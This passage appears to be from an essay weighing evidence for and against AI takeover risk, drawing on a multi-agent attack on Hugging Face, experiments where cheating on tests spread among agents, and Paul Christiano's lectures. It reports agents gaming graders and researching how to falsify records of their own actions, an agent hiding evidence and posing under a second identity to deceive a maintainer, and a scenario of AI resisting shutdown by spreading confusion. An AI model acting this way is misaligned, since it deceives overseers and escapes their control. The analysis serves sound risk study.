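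The events before the attack offer some evidence about how people respond to warnings. In early July, a flood of activity from agents crashed one of OpenAI's internal systems. The company investigated, paused some evaluations, fixed a weakness and wiped an earlier message board. It restarted the experiments on July 7, and by the next day agents had built a new board. One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one we will get. The failed fix at one company makes it a little more likely that people will respond badly to larger accidents, but a disaster that cost billions of dollars would put far more pressure on them.

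Neither the attack nor the experiments show that such behaviour would grow until humans lost control. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment on July 12, for reasons METR couldn't determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Some agents that lost access decided to wait. An AI taking over would have to keep its computers running while people tried to turn them off. METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

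The cheating in Vaid's experiments spread from agent to agent but didn't persist well. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to another problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. The figure was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes. A takeover would require the unwanted behaviour to survive many such changes of task and agent, so anyone who gives that premise a 40% probability is still relying mostly on judgement.

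### Evidence for a lower estimate

Some details of the same events are reassuring. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents exercises they could not pass honestly. The agents researched how to falsify records of their own actions, but the investigators found that the agents were nearly always trying to fool an automated scorer and rarely thought about hiding from people. When one agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. These observations fit the argument in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that AI failures are usually related to the task rather than to a hidden goal.

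That paper also argued that developers could trust AI systems to monitor one another. The evidence for this is mixed. None of the agents tried to alert a human, and METR found only three to six that considered it, but nobody had asked them to act as monitors. When Vaid gave that job to an AI reviewer, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But catching the cheats didn't stop cheating from spreading, and 34% of the agents that saw them then cheated too.

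Agents can also restrain each other. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. When an honest agent posted a warning, 12 cheated, and after a second warning only 2 did. The technology site tbreak describes a separate study of 100 agents in which about 24% acted as whistleblowers after a cheat spread. They audited fake results and filed complaints, but they had no way to enforce the rules and couldn't stop the cheating.

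The differences between models are the strongest evidence against the premise that alignment is hard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule in every case, and reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. If one company can already train a model to resist this pressure, others may be able to do the same. But a single kind of test can't establish that, and Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's models.

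Vaid's results also suggest a less alarming reason for the cheating, which is that many agents may have taken the system's acceptance of a cheat as permission. When Vaid told 68 agents working alone that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 cheated. Among 68 agents in teams who weren't told this and saw no teammate's work, only 4 did. Clearer instructions might prevent much of the cheating. Carlsmith would lower his probability for the alignment premise if such fixes kept working on more capable systems, but he would have less reason to do so if each new model found a different way around the rules.

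### Christiano's warning

At the Toronto lectures in November 2026, Paul Christiano began with what he called his most important sentence, that there is a "high risk" of AI takeover within three years. Wells reports that he added that the field had recently seen roughly what he would expect to see shortly before something very bad happened.

His reason concerns how companies train AI. The journalist Shivaune Field (2026) explains in *'Sock puppets'* that companies reward their systems for high scores, which isn't the same as rewarding them for helping people. More capable systems are learning to game the grading. Christiano helped invent one of the main training methods of this kind, in which people rate a model's answers.

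He gave an example from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code on a public site to complete a challenge, and the person who maintained the software obstructed it. The agent hid the evidence and used a second identity to pose as an ordinary user and argue that the request was reasonable. The agents in the Hugging Face attack rarely seemed to consider deceiving a human directly, but this one did it, so that reassuring finding doesn't hold for every system.

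Christiano also expects AI to become much more capable very soon. His view changed partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three unless the industry slows down. He thinks better grading will help with the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control, as Patel summarises.

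These figures can be roughly compared with Carlsmith's. Christiano puts the risk of takeover within a year at significantly more than 10% if developers race ahead. If takeover would require superintelligence, which has a one-in-three chance of arriving, his estimate implies a more than 30% chance that superintelligence would lead to takeover within the year (0.10 ÷ 0.33). Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth premises together imply only about a 10% chance that the systems he describes would take over by 2070 (0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40). The difference may be partly because Christiano is talking about more powerful systems.

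Again, the premise about scaling up to a takeover has the least direct evidence. Christiano describes how it might happen in a lecture covered by Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. If a government tried to shut down AI, the systems could recruit human allies and spread confusion. An ordinary person might not be able to tell whether AI was out of control or the government was abusing its power. This is plausible, and the agent with the second identity did something similar on a tiny scale, but nobody has seen an AI divide a country in this way.

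The critics' story can't easily explain why Christiano has become more worried about the near future, because the field had the same founders in 2023, when he put the overall chance of takeover at 22%. Growing alarm among his friends might have influenced him, but so might the new evidence he cites. A critic would do better to argue that score-seeking systems will remain controllable, or that superintelligence is much further away.

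### What people look for and what they find

A debunker can reply that the field's history also shaped this evidence, since AI safety researchers mostly look for misalignment and so mostly find it. METR's investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, which both work on misalignment. If as many people had spent the past decade looking for executives who planned to use AI to seize power, they might have found just as many worrying cases.

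Uneven research effort is a good objection to using the evidence to compare risks. Suppose there are 100 detectable warning signs of misaligned AI and 100 of people using AI to concentrate power. A large field finds 60 of the first kind, while a few researchers find 5 of the second. Counting the discoveries would suggest that signs of misalignment are twelve times as common, although the two kinds are equally common. The 60 discoveries are still real, and finding the other 95 signs of power concentration wouldn't make those 60 less worrying.

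The Hugging Face attack didn't depend on anyone's search for misalignment either. OpenAI's security investigation began because a system crashed, and the exercises were meant to measure hacking skill. Vaid works at Harvard Business School and took his hypothesis partly from psychologists' research on how people imitate rule-breaking. Other people could have noticed the same behaviour without reading Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

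Unequal searching can also distort the absolute level if researchers publish alarming results and not the others. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a tendency to sabotage its developers. Twenty teams run a test that always detects the tendency if it exists and gives a false alarm 5% of the time if it doesn't. She hears that at least one team found sabotage. If she thinks only one team ran the test, her estimate should rise to 69%. If she knows that twenty did, it should rise only to about 15%, because at least one false alarm was likely anyway. If she then hears that the other nineteen found nothing, she can rule the tendency out, because every team would have detected it.

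Vaid registered his experiments in advance and reported the disappointing results, including the 3,055 agents that followed the rule and the model that never cheated, so he is unlikely to have picked out only the alarming ones. Other researchers may still have left such results unpublished.

Tests built to provoke failure can mislead in a similar way. In most of his experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat himself, so his 94% is the cheating rate among agents that had seen an accepted cheat. The rate was 4% among agents that had seen only honest work. At those rates, if 1 in 100 agents in everyday use saw an accepted cheat, about 5% of all agents would cheat. If half saw one, about 49% would. To estimate the danger in practice, we need to know how often a first cheat arises without being planted, which Vaid leaves to future research. It can happen, since 33% of agents in one experiment cheated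 before seeing any teammate's work.

In the Hugging Face case, METR found that over 90% of the agents already active on the message board joined the attack. But OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and most never used the board. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the agents that found it were probably already looking for ways to cheat. Taking 90% as the share of all AI agents willing to attack a company would therefore be a large mistake.

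Missing evidence can also make the risk look too low. Companies have reasons to keep embarrassing incidents quiet, and outsiders learn little about those that no independent investigator sees. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's account. The investigators also acknowledged that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting them in affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, although they stood by their conclusions. A critic who suspects that the published evidence exaggerates the danger should ask how many tests found nothing and how many incidents companies never disclosed.
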